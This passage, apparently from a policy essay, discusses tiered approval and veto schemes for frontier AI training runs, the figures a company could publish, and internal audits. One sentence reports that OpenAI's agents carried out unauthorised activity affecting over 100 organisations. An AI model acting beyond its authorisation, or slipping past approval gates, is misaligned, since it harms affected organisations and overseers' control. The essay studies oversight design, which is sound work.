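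OpenAI's training guidelines come closer to tier 4 than any other rules a company has written for itself. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the approval process. Another team member writes a dissenting report on the safety case, and the people responsible for the run must answer it. Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on it.

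| Proposal | What it sorts | What puts a case in the strictest group | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative scheme | Runs and deployments | The highest of three scores | Committee, board or outside assessor |
| Toh and Jain | Access to AI systems | The highest of four measures | An independent body certifies the tier |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Frontier training runs | The passage of time and rising risk | Eventually, the government |
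| Amodei | Frontier models | Capability that outruns safeguards | Government or licensed testers |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Reinforcement learning runs at the frontier | No sorting within the group | Each senior reviewer |

The individual vetoes improve on OpenAI's 2025 framework, in which the safety group only advises. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The chief executive can influence the jobs of all three named reviewers, so tier 4 adds a board and an outsider.

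### Figures to publish

A company could follow the scheme on paper and still approve every training run. Publishing five figures for each tier every quarter would make that harder to hide.

The number of refusals means little alone, as the three hypothetical boards showed, so the company should also publish the number of amendments. An amendment is a request that reviewers approved only after changing its terms, for instance by removing network access. A committee that refuses no requests but amends a third of them is still affecting them, but one that does neither for a year should be tested with planted requests. The same report should list changes to the scheme's limits, with dates, because raising a limit the week before a large run would otherwise look like routine maintenance.

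The company should publish waiting times for the slowest tenth of requests as well as the average. If the wait for tier 3 grows to three weeks, people will start looking for ways to score a 2. The emergency share means something different here than it does in IT departments. Because the emergency path is closed to anything that adds risk, a high share may mean that staff are quick to shut things down, which is good, or that the safeguards keep failing, which is bad. The company should also publish how many emergency steps the second person later judged not to qualify.

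Counting incidents by tier tests whether the scheme sorts work correctly. Each incident should count against the tier in which the company approved the work, even if someone later decides that the tier was wrong. Serious incidents in tier 1 would mean the scores are missing something. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so OpenAI has enough cases to try this now. It could score each job that caused trouble and see how many the scheme would have sent to a committee.

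The top tier will have too few runs for its incident count to prove much. Even if five companies each did 20 such runs a year and published their figures in the same format, a year without an incident in those 100 runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. The runs would also differ more across companies than within one.

Somebody also has to check the figures. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, of the surrounding systems, and of governance, which includes release gates, escalation and the power to override controls. They rate governance audits as the cheapest of the three and the slowest to go out of date, because decision rights change less often than models do. An annual audit could therefore cover the rules for approval, but the scores given to individual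 runs would need checking more often. The auditor should pick some of those runs herself from the scheduler's records, since a run that nobody submitted for approval won't appear in the published figures.
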